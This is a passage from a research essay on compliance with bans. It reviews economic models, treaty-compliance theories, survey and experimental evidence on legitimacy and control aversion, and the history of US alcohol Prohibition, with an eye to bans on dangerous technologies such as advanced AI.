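p = e + (1 − e)q.

If officials detect 2 percent of violations on their own, a violator's chance of detection is about 90 percent when nine in ten people obey, but about 7 percent when one in twenty obeys. The lower figure is below the 10 percent needed in the earlier example, even though officials work just as hard and the penalty is the same.

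Law-breaking can therefore snowball. Each new violator is one fewer person who can report the others, so violation becomes safer and attracts more people. The same law with the same fine can lead to full compliance or widespread violation, depending on what people expect of one another. In the model, a large enough fine rules out widespread violation, because some people always prefer to obey and will report those who don't. With a small increase in the fine, fewer people break the law, but those who still do go further, because the violators they now expect to meet are more extreme.

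Compliance also depends on how quickly legislators tighten a law. In a version of the model with successive generations, a sudden, much stricter limit leads the entire first generation under it to break the law. Their elders, whom the new limit exempts, could report them, but would then have to deal with partners who behave very differently from themselves. So the elders keep quiet, as the young expect, and some law-breaking continues in later generations. If legislators reach the same limit in small steps, each generation complies and sets the norm to which the next one adapts. Acemoglu and Jackson proved this for a special case, in which official detection is weak and people care far more about matching their partners than about their own preferences. The proof shows one way abrupt laws can fail, but not how often they do.

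In a 2014 column about the research, Acemoglu and Jackson gave smoking as an example of gradual change. Governments banned it first in public places such as restaurants and cinemas, then in shared and private offices, and norms changed along the way. But outside enforcement can sometimes overcome a hostile norm. The 2017 paper describes how federal civil rights laws quickly changed norms in the American South, where racism and discrimination had been common as recently as the late 1950s.

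A ban on a dangerous technology may be easier to start than a ban on smoking or tax evasion. If nobody has built the technology yet, hardly anyone has to change their behaviour, and there is less need to introduce the ban gradually. In the model, people are also more willing to obey when violations seriously harm the violator's partner, because only those who obey can report violations. For example, a technician who would be the first person infected by an illegal pathogen has a strong reason to call the authorities.

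But violators can choose whom they work with. Acemoglu and Jackson expect private reporting to be weaker against activities such as smuggling and racketeering, in which law-breakers mostly deal with each other, and a secret weapons laboratory with a loyal staff is more like these than like an ordinary business. In another extension of the model, an excessively strict law against one kind of behaviour can also make laws against others ineffective. If the police treat much of a neighbourhood as criminals for minor drug offences, its residents won't help them against gangs. A ban on dangerous AI that made offenders of people who own ordinary gaming computers might likewise silence some who would otherwise have reported a large illegal project.

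States can also pay for reports. The US tax authority offers informants up to 30 percent of the taxes and penalties it recovers, and one former banker received more than $100 million. Such rewards can make detection more likely even when informants don't believe in the rule, provided that someone outside the conspiracy, or disloyal to it, knows what is going on.

### Bans that a single violation would defeat

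Suppose now that nearly everyone believes in a ban, but that a single violation would be catastrophic. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation would survive once many people had the means to end it. If N actors are capable of a fatal violation, and each commits one with probability r in any year, independently of the others, the probability of no violation in y years is

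(1 − r)^(N × y).

For 1,000 capable actors over 100 years, the exponent is 100,000, so a 90 percent chance of no violation requires r to be about one in a million a year. If r were one in ten thousand, each actor would still be very law-abiding, but the expected number of violations would be ten, and the chance of none would be less than 0.005 percent.

If belief in the rule reduces the number of would-be violators from 1,000 to 10, the tolerable rate for each rises a hundredfold, to about one in ten thousand a year. Even that reduction may not be enough. If each of the ten tried once a century on average and nobody stopped them, a violation would still be almost certain.

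Enforcers would therefore have to stop most of the remaining attempts before they succeeded. The table assumes that each person who rejects the ban attempts a violation once a century on average, and that 1,000 people have the means to attempt one.

| Share who refuse to violate because they believe in the ban | Expected attempts in 100 years | Share of attempts that enforcers must stop for a 90 percent chance of no violation |
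|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99.99 percent |
| 90 percent | 100 | 99.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 | 99 percent |

The two effects multiply, so persuading nine people in ten and stopping nine in ten of the remaining attempts prevents as many violations as persuading 99 in 100 with no enforcement. Legitimacy may also help enforcers stop attempts, since people who believe in a ban are more likely to report a colleague who is preparing to break it.

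These figures assume that everyone who rejects the ban is equally likely to act. Sotos noted that if even one capable actor is certain to act, the chance of survival in the model is zero, however reluctant the others are. Other people's belief in the ban then helps only if it leads someone to expose that actor in time.

Limiting who has the means to misuse a technology can achieve as much as persuading people not to misuse it. To estimate how many people might be able to misuse a future genetic technique, Sotos counted those who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. According to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), civilisation would have a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended it. If creating the plague cost so much that only 2,755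 organisations could attempt it, the median would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, and publishing papers is a crude measure of the ability to build and spread a weapon, but the ratio between the two medians depends only on how many actors have the means. If that number grew by 2 percent a year, as it might while a technology spread, as much risk would accumulate in about 55 years as a constant number would pose in a century.

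Many bans can work despite some violations, however. If total harm is proportional to the number of violations, persuading 90 percent of violators to stop removes about 90 percent of the harm, even if nobody pursues the rest. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of American interstate highways, where traffic averages perhaps ten miles an hour above the speed limit and most communities and police forces seem comfortable with that. They argue that treaties, too, usually need only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which is higher when national security is at stake.

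### Why states keep or break treaties

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, assumed that states tend to comply with treaties, though they admitted that nobody can prove this statistically. They argued that governments help shape the treaties they join, officials follow rules because reconsidering every decision takes a lot of work, and leaders feel some obligation to obey the law. In their view, states seldom break treaties deliberately, and more often fail to comply because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity, or the required changes take time.

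Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Rich states can also struggle to enforce controls. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although their governments were among the most willing and able to control such exports.

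As remedies, Chayes and Chayes favour better procedures for settling disputes over what a treaty requires, technical and financial help, openness about what each state is doing, and sustained pressure on governments to explain suspicious conduct. They warn that more precise wording creates loopholes. They cite a large radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A treaty on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, and this one was some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, but it made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome, so the case involved a threat as well as persuasion.

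Downs and colleagues reply that this approach works mainly because most treaties require little. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes, but only because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose treaties they expect to be able to keep. To learn whether enforcement matters, researchers have to compare treaties by depth, meaning how far they require states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

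The argument rests on a model of two states that agree to cut tariffs. Each gains by cheating until the other retaliates by suspending the agreement. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so retaliation has to last longer to deter cheating. In the paper's numerical example, with starting tariffs of 100 percent, two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

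In trade agreements, deeper commitments have come with stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members used authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation automatically unless the offender withdraws the measure or pays compensation. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious arms control agreement, had no such enforcement and suffered serious cheating that ambiguous wording does not explain. The United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

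Both sides cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as support for their view. For more than two decades, an international maritime organisation tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little effect. In 1978 it required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships discharge, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule raised both the chance of detection (p) and the penalty (F), we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

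Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining some arms control agreements. Around the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts, including a 40 percent cut in strategic nuclear warheads, without any provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that these may be real exceptions, but suggest that the cuts were shallower than they look because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. That is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. Depth is measured against a guess about what states would have done anyway, so the theory's defenders can always describe a treaty that survived without enforcement as shallow. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

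*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a broader review of the evidence by Poirier and Hoffman, gives Downs and colleagues some support. It reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms could make other treaties more effective.

### What a demanding ban would need

The two theories make different predictions about a ban on something that several powerful states badly want. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most breaches would come from vague definitions, or from companies and laboratories that governments had failed to control. Better ways of settling disputes, openness about what each state is doing, and help for weaker states would prevent many of them. Widespread cheating would suggest that the original bargain had ignored some members' interests, and the remedy would be to renegotiate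 it. If Downs and colleagues are right, aid and dispute settlement would not be enough, because some governments would understand the rules and still gain by breaking them. The ban would need penalties proportional to that gain. Without them, states would probably refuse to join, weaken the text or cheat.

Even if deliberate violations are as rare as Chayes and Chayes believe, they could be too common for a technology that a single state could use to do irreversible harm. Suppose ten states can build it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of deliberately breaking the ban. The probability that none does so in fifty years is about 61 percent. The examples Chayes and Chayes give mostly concern treaties that could survive a breach. The Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, stood for years without destroying the missile defence agreement, and the two governments had time to argue about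 it.

A state that breaks a ban will probably deny it. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* finds that members of disarmament treaties have very rarely violated them openly since the Second World War. North Korea claimed to be in full compliance even while it was refusing to admit nuclear inspectors. Such denials suggest that governments care about appearing to obey, and so might be open to persuasion. They also mean that other states cannot take a government's word that it is complying, and need an independent way to detect cheating.

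One state's violation may lead others to break the ban too. Kaplow (2014) argues that in many areas, including arms control, a government's decision to comply depends on whether it expects many others to comply, which it judges from the institution's record. Chayes and Chayes think theorists exaggerate this danger, since states that benefit from a treaty often keep to it despite some cheating. Chayes and Chayes do accept that enough defections, or one flagrant breach by a major power, could make the treaty collapse. A ban is more likely to survive a breach if the other members would still be better off without the technology, but they have a strong reason to follow a violator that gains a decisive military or economic lead.

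How much a ban demands of governments depends partly on whether they expect catastrophe or riches from the technology. A ban can also become more demanding without any change in its text if the technology becomes cheaper or more useful. In 1996, Downs and colleagues saw signs that the agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening because the weapons had become relatively cheaper. A penalty that deterred violations when a ban began may be too small a generation later.

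## What do experiments and surveys show about why people comply?

Theorists disagree about how much people's belief in a rule affects whether they obey it, and whether enforcement strengthens or weakens that belief. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary citizens. Researchers have asked them about their own law-breaking and about the police, had them play games for money, and compared what they said about Covid rules with what they later did.

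### Fair treatment and obedience

The best-known evidence that legitimacy leads to obedience comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in spring 1984 and called 804 of them again a year later. They asked people about their views of the police and courts, their recent dealings with them, and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. Tyler defined legitimacy as trust in the police and a felt obligation to obey them. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often. According to *Procedural Justice in Policing*, a later review, the link held when Tyler controlled for age, gender, race, income and education.

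Tyler also asked people how likely they thought punishment was and whether they thought the law was morally right. *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's (1991) review of the book, reports that personal morality and legitimacy mattered most in people's decisions to comply. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. He attributed legitimacy mainly to procedural justice, meaning how fairly people think authorities make decisions, regardless of the outcome. People cared especially about having a chance to present their side. If Tyler is right, even companies that lose money from a ban might obey it, provided they thought legislators had listened to them and applied the rules evenly.

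Hamilton praised the study but thought its two-wave results most needed replication. They rest on the smallest samples, since only 291 people in the second wave had serious dealings with the police or courts, and other causal models might fit the same answers. Hamilton also suspected that the theory might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies. Revolutionaries usually complain about unfair distribution rather than unfair procedures, and the freedom to complain may not satisfy people who are short of food.

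Many researchers have since repeated Tyler's questions elsewhere. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Walters and Bolger pooled 196 correlations from 64 studies covering about 112,000 participants. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

| Correlation between | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
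| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Fair treatment and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

People who feel fairly treated are thus considerably more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate, but legitimacy is only weakly related to obeying the law. A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in legitimacy account for about 2 percent of differences in compliance, and 0.23 means about 5 percent. In the studies that followed people over time, fair treatment was reliably linked to compliance only through legitimacy. Multiplying the two steps of that path gives about 0.07, so a large improvement in how fairly people feel treated would go with a small improvement in compliance.

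The results also vary widely by place. The correlation between legitimacy and compliance was about zero in Ukraine and 0.43 in a sample of 110 Australians. It was stronger in North America than elsewhere, which gives some support to Hamilton's suspicion. But stable democracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.21 among Chinese school students and 0.15 among Nigerian ones, compared with 0.04 among adults in Finland and 0.05 in the Netherlands.

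Such correlations do not show that legitimacy causes obedience. A cautious person may both respect the police and keep to the speed limit, and frequently breaking the law may lead someone to resent the police. In a 2017 exchange in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that it was premature to reform policing based on such evidence, and Tyler replied that the evidence was sufficient. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), Nagin and Telep reviewed the newer studies and reached much the same conclusion about crime as they had in 2017. *The limits of procedural justice* likewise accepts that fairness and legitimacy are associated, but finds little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer would substantially improve public cooperation.

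The most direct test is to change how the police behave and see how people respond. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (Mazerolle et al., 2013) reviewed programmes in which officers tried to listen, stay neutral and show respect. The programmes made people more satisfied with the police and more compliant and cooperative, but did not make them see the police as more legitimate. This is a problem for Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment leads people to obey by making the police seem legitimate. Fair treatment may work for a simpler reason, for instance because people who are treated politely are less inclined to be difficult.

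### Certain punishment and severe punishment

Research on crime suggests that people respond differently to the chance of punishment and to its severity, although the deterrence formula, which assumes they weigh the expected penalty, predicts that doubling either would deter them equally. Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence for the effect of certainty than for that of severity. Nagin added that the evidence for certainty is almost entirely about the chance of being caught, not about what happens in court afterwards. Lengthening sentences that are already long appears to deter very little.

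*Behavioural responses to Covid-19 health certification*, a review of early research, describes a November 2020 survey of 2,090 people in Britain about compulsory Covid vaccination. About 65 percent said they would have the vaccine and about 25 percent said they would not, whatever legal penalty the question mentioned. This is weak evidence, because people were saying what they would do before a vaccine was available, but it is consistent with the research on crime.

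For a ban on a technology, this favours spending on inspectors and informants over making penalties harsher. However, the research mostly concerns common crimes, whose perpetrators often act on impulse or do not know the penalty. A company considering a secret project would have lawyers who know the exact penalty, and might respond to severity more than people who commit common crimes do.

### Rules that people choose for themselves

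Laboratory games can separate causes that surveys cannot, because the experimenter decides who faces which rule. In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing. Schmelz (2020) writes in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* that when nobody can punish, many players usually contribute at first, then stop as they become discouraged or angry at those who don't.

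The economists Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested whether a penalty too small to deter a purely selfish player could prevent this. For example, a player who gains 10 by keeping the money and is fined 4 is still 6 better off. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions Are Non-deterrent* (2006) compared groups with no penalty, a mild one and a severe one. The mild penalty achieved little when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much higher when the players had voted for it. The vote led players to expect that others would contribute, and those who expected this tended to contribute too.

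The result fits Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people obey as long as they think others will. But groups that vote for a penalty may contain more cooperative people to begin with, which could also explain the result. It is also weak evidence about how long the benefit of a vote lasts, because the players who obeyed had just taken part in the vote, unlike most people living under a fifty-year-old ban.

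For *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman had 1,543 Ugandan farmers play a public-goods game in which one person, the monitor, could punish players who contributed little. Some groups elected their monitor, and in others the experimenters chose one at random. Farmers contributed more under elected monitors, although both kinds of monitor had the same powers. The players were adults who belonged to real farming organisations, which makes the result more persuasive than one from students. But an election changes who holds the post as well as how people regard it, and some groups may have picked a neighbour they already feared or admired.

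Punishment can also lead people to cooperate when it doesn't threaten them. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, cite an experiment in which players contributed more when they knew that free-riders would be punished, even if they were exempt themselves. Since the exempt players had no punishment to fear, they were presumably reassured that others would not take advantage of them.

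### When enforcement makes people less willing

Enforcement can also make people less willing to do what is required, an effect called control aversion. Psychologists explain it partly by reactance, the unpleasant feeling people get when someone threatens their freedom. People may also take an order as a sign that the government does not trust them, or feel that they no longer need to think about what is right. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, similarly warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules.

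The economist Katrin Schmelz surveyed 4,799 people in Germany about control aversion in April and May 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. They rated how far they agreed to follow each of five measures, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully), first if the government strongly recommended it and then if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. Schmelz counted people as control-averse towards a measure if they agreed less when it was compulsory.

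People reacted most strongly against compulsion for the contact-tracing app, which would have used their movement data to warn them of infections. Thirty-six percent fully agreed to use it if it was voluntary, but only 18 percent did if it was compulsory, and the share who rejected it outright rose from 22 to 41 percent. Compulsion also lowered average agreement to vaccination and to limits on social contact. It did not significantly change average agreement to masks and travel limits, because about as many people became more willing as became less willing.

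Control aversion ranged from 25 percent of respondents for travel limits to 40 percent for the app. But roughly half of the respondents gave the same answer whether a measure was voluntary or compulsory, and only 7 percent were control-averse on all five measures. Most people who disliked compulsion objected to it only for some measures, especially those that involved their phones or their bodies.

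People who distrusted the government were more control-averse on every measure. Those who trusted *other people* were also more control-averse, perhaps because they thought their neighbours would behave well without being forced. So when the public distrusts a government, fewer people will follow its advice and more will resent its orders. Enforcement could also do harm in a community that already polices itself well, such as a scientific field whose members agree that certain experiments are wrong.

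Schmelz found less control aversion among people who had grown up in communist East Germany, a state that watched its citizens closely, made vaccination compulsory and restricted travel. The difference was clearest among people who were at least 20 when the Berlin Wall fell. In that group, East Germans were less control-averse than West Germans on every measure except masks, which neither state had required. The gap was modest, about 13 to 16 percent of a standard deviation, and it was smaller among younger people. If it shrank at a constant rate, it would disappear in about three generations.

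This is one of the few pieces of evidence about how coercion changes attitudes over decades, and it suggests that people can get used to being coerced. If so, a generation raised under close inspection might resent it less than the first generation did. But nobody assigned Germans to East or West at random. Schmelz and Bowles note that social relations east of the Elbe were more authoritarian for centuries before communism, so some of the difference may be older than the East German state. People may also tolerate enforcement without believing in the rule. In a later survey, people born in East Germany were more willing than others to accept compulsory vaccination but less willing to be vaccinated voluntarily.

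### How opinions changed during the pandemic

That later survey was part of a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) compares the answers 2,653 Germans gave in spring 2020 with their answers that autumn. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated if it was compulsory fell from 44 to 28 percent, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Agreement to voluntary vaccination hardly changed, with about two-thirds in favour both times, so the new opposition was to compulsion rather than to the vaccine.

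The drop was concentrated among people who had lost trust in public institutions between the two surveys. Comparing the same person at two dates removes the influence of fixed traits such as upbringing, so this is better evidence that trust matters than a single survey can provide. Schmelz and Bowles's estimate of the effect of trust was less than a third as large when they used changes within individuals as when they compared different people at one time. A single survey can therefore overstate the effect, and most of the studies behind the pooled correlation between legitimacy and compliance questioned people only once. Average trust stayed high, so a general loss of trust can't explain why so many people withdrew their agreement.

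Opposition to compulsory vaccination had fallen back from 43 percent to 32 percent by May 2021, when Schmelz and Bowles surveyed the panel for the third time. Of the 2,018 people who answered all three surveys, 3.3 percent consistently opposed voluntary vaccination and 16.5 percent consistently opposed compulsory vaccination. Three-quarters of those consistent opponents of compulsory vaccination had at some point been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily. Some of the apparent changes of mind were probably careless answers. Assuming that all of them were, Schmelz and Bowles calculated that the true share of firm opponents could be as high as 6 percent for voluntary vaccination and 30 percent for compulsory vaccination, so firm opposition would still be much more common when vaccination was compulsory.

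Timing also mattered, because compulsion reduces goodwill most when many people are still willing to comply voluntarily. By summer 2021 most willing Germans had been vaccinated, and the survey suggested that a mandate would then have had little net effect on the attitudes of the rest.

### Rules about everyday life and rules about climate

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) tests whether control aversion was peculiar to the pandemic. The survey asked 3,306 Germans in April 2022 about five ways of cutting carbon emissions, and asked some of them about the Covid measures again. The average loss of agreement under enforcement was 52 percent greater for the climate rules than for the Covid measures. For example, 43 percent fully agreed to heat their living room to no more than 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 15 percent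 if it was compulsory.

Limits on meat and home heating met strong resistance. A ban on short-haul flights produced the fewest control-averse answers of the five climate rules, and respondents were least likely to say that it restricted their freedom. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that this is because Germans can take a train instead. By the same reasoning, people would probably resent a ban on a dangerous technology less if they had a safe substitute for it. It would also matter whether the ban applied inside their homes.

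People who believed a measure worked were also generally less averse to compulsion. Those convinced that masks and travel limits were effective agreed with them more when they were compulsory than when they were voluntary. For most of the climate rules, control aversion was much weaker among people who thought the rule would help, though not for the rules on meat and heating. Disliking a rule could also lead people to think it ineffective. A keen driver, for example, may prefer to believe that banning cars from city centres is useless. Trust in public institutions had only modest effects here.

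Schmelz and Bowles also tested whether two messages would make enforcement more acceptable. Some respondents read that free-riders would be punished, and others read that cutting emissions was a shared moral duty. Neither message had any noticeable effect. The failure of the first casts doubt on the idea, supported by public-goods games, that people welcome enforcement because it restrains others. One possible reason for the difference is that players in a game lose money to free-riders within minutes, while survey respondents only read about free-riders and lose nothing.

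In Schmelz and Bowles's model, a temporary ban on petrol cars in cities makes people resentful, but still gets enough of them to buy electric cars that chargers become common and prices fall. Most people then choose electric cars without being forced, and the government can lift the ban. If the resentment is too strong, sales collapse once the ban ends, but Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should avoid bans. The model depends on electric cars becoming better value as more people buy them, and with a ban on a lucrative technology, there may be nothing comparable to keep people complying without enforcement.

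### What people did when the rules became compulsory

All these surveys asked whether people were comfortable doing something, not whether they would obey an order to do it. Schmelz and Bowles chose this wording because they expected most Germans to say they would obey the law. Where measures stayed voluntary, the answers predicted behaviour well. In the survey, 36 percent had fully agreed to use the tracing app, and about 37 percent of Germans with a suitable phone downloaded it in its first six weeks. In May 2021, 73 percent of adults were willing to be vaccinated or already fully vaccinated, and by late July the same share had had at least one dose.

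Resistance to compulsion predicted behaviour much less well. In summer 2021 France, Germany and Italy began to require a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test for entry to places such as restaurants. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the certificates led an extra 13 percent of the population to get vaccinated by the end of the year in France, 10 percent in Italy and 6 percent in Germany, more than surveys had predicted. The estimates depend on a model of how vaccination would otherwise have spread, and the German effect became statistically clear only in late November. The certificates were also milder than a vaccine mandate, because people could take a test instead.

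Employers' mandates put more pressure on people. In an American survey reported by PBN's *Are workplace vaccine mandates prompting some employees to quit*, 48 percent of vaccine-hesitant workers said they would leave or look for another job if their employer required vaccination. When Houston Methodist Hospital required it, 153 workers resigned or were fired, according to GBH's *Lots of people say they'll quit over vaccine mandates* (2021). They were about 4 percent of the roughly 3,750 workers who had been unvaccinated, out of a workforce of 25,000. Hundreds more received exemptions or deferrals. Small losses can still disrupt services. Barry, Christiano and Neimand (2021), in *Half of Unvaccinated Workers Say They'd Rather Quit Than Get a Shot*, mention a hospital in New York state that had to close its maternity ward when dozens of staff left.

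Broader studies mostly find that compulsion raised vaccination. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* links American state mandates to an increase of 3 to 6 percentage points in vaccination, from a baseline of 84 to 88 percent. Nearly all of the increase came within four weeks. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, which covers eight countries, reports a temporary or delayed rise after mandates in some places, no significant effect in others, and a continuing fall in daily doses in Austria.

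People can comply with a rule and remain bitter about it. *When I had concerns about my own patients*, a study of health workers in the Canadian province of Alberta, collected 80 written responses about the mandates, of which 66 were negative. Fourteen of the 15 fully vaccinated respondents were among the critics. The responses don't show how common such feelings were.

Researchers disagree about whether such bitterness affects later behaviour. In surveys and experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States, *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that anger at a Covid mandate could reduce people's intention to have a flu vaccine. But in other experiments, *State policies increase vaccination by shaping social norms* found that policies in favour of vaccination raised people's intention to get vaccinated, apparently by suggesting that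 others approved of it.

The evidence from American states is just as contested. Rains and Richards reported that people in states with Covid vaccine mandates later got fewer boosters and flu vaccines than people in states that had banned such requirements. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, objected that their comparison adjusted for states' Covid vaccination rates. If mandates raise those rates, a state that needed a mandate to reach the same rate as another probably had a more reluctant population, so the adjustment makes mandates look harmful. Fitzgerald found that without the adjustment, states with mandates had higher uptake of both boosters and flu vaccines.

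The Covid evidence suggests that people do resent being controlled, but that most obey anyway when they would otherwise lose a job or a normal social life. Control aversion is therefore a smaller threat to obedience in the short run than the surveys alone would suggest. It may matter more for whether voters keep supporting a rule and whether people help to enforce it, but few of these studies measured those outcomes.

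### From citizens to laboratories and states

Applying these findings to a ban on a dangerous technology requires a lot of extrapolation. Tyler followed people for a year and the German surveys covered two years, so neither could observe a rule outliving the people who made it. The East German comparison covers decades, but it is not an experiment, and it measures how people felt about enforcement, not whether they broke the rules.

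The stakes in these studies were also low. Someone who speeds or keeps the money in a public-goods game gains little, and a modest sense of obligation may outweigh that gain. Nobody has tested whether it would restrain the head of a company who could make billions, or a general who believes a rival is about to acquire a decisive weapon.

Average compliance is the wrong measure if a few violators can do all the harm. A survey of several thousand citizens can detect a shift of a few percentage points in willingness to comply. But if only ten laboratories can build the technology, the survey cannot predict what their directors will do, and those directors are not a random sample of the public. Surveys of citizens are even less informative about governments, which decide through officials, armies and parliaments and have no equivalent of the employer who can dismiss a nurse.

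The evidence probably applies best to people who work in such laboratories. Like the staff at Houston Methodist, they are professionals with careers to lose, and most might comply with a rule they dislike. But an employer can check a vaccination once, whereas inspectors have to keep checking that a scientist isn't doing banned work. Schmelz thought enforcement was most promising for measures that others can easily see, such as masks, and least promising for those that people can quietly evade. Detecting a secret research project may therefore depend heavily on whether colleagues would report it even if they resent the ban.

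## What happened when states banned alcohol and opium?

Bans on alcohol and opium show how coercion works when many people want a product and almost anyone can make it. A still fits in a cellar, and a farmer can hide poppies among wheat. The political scientist Ethan Nadelmann counted goods like these among the hardest to suppress. A dangerous technology might become as hard to suppress if it became cheap enough, as Barnett expects advanced AI to. The bans are also well documented, through police records of arrests, hospital records of deaths and, later, satellite images of poppy fields.

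### Prohibition in the United States

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Amending the Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In the House of Representatives, support came almost equally from both main parties. Temperance groups with roots in Protestant churches had already spent decades winning local and state bans. In a draft of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, the economist Camilo García-Jimeno (2011) reports that almost 80 percent of American counties had some form of prohibition just before the amendment, up from no more than 15 percent in 1900. Few bans have started with a stronger democratic mandate, and this one was also introduced gradually, an approach supported by Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

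The Volstead Act was strict, covering any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol, but Congress spent little on enforcing it. Legislators expected most people to obey and local police to deal with the rest, so they set up only a modest federal force. Enforcement therefore depended on what local voters wanted. Even in Oklahoma, which had its own state ban, a judge said that no candidate for sheriff could win if voters knew he meant to enforce Prohibition. In big cities such as New York, Boston and Detroit, people largely ignored the national ban and the police did little to stop them.

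Federal courts could not keep up with Prohibition cases. Prohibition prosecutions rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80 percent of all federal criminal prosecutions. To clear the backlog, courts held "bargain days", on which offenders pleaded guilty and paid a small fine. Because more arrests led to lighter punishment, the expected penalty probably rose much less than the number of cases. New York repealed its Prohibition enforcement law in 1923, and several other states had done the same by 1928.

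### How much less Americans drank

Illegal sellers published no accounts, so economists infer how much people drank from the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used mortality, mental health and crime statistics, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60–70 percent. Repeal made almost no immediate difference, and consumption returned to roughly its old level over the next decade. By the early 1930s, the law was probably preventing little drinking beyond what poverty, habit or the new alcohol taxes would have prevented without it.

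Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests have serious weaknesses as measures of drinking. A damaged liver can partly recover when a drinker stops, so cirrhosis deaths fall soon after drinking falls, but they may take years or decades to rise when drinking rises. Arrests also depend on policing, and they would fall if officers lost interest in drunkenness, even if people drank as much as before.

Even an accurate estimate of drinking would not show how much the law reduced it. Some of the fall in cirrhosis deaths came before 1920, and *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had very little effect on them. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) tried to isolate the effect of national Prohibition and concluded that it was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. One possible reason is that bootleggers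 paid no taxes and ignored regulations, so they could sell at prices not far above the old ones. By contrast, *Prohibition, Alcohol, and Murder* (Jensen, 2000) found that state bans and their enforcement did reduce drinking, though they also raised the murder rate.

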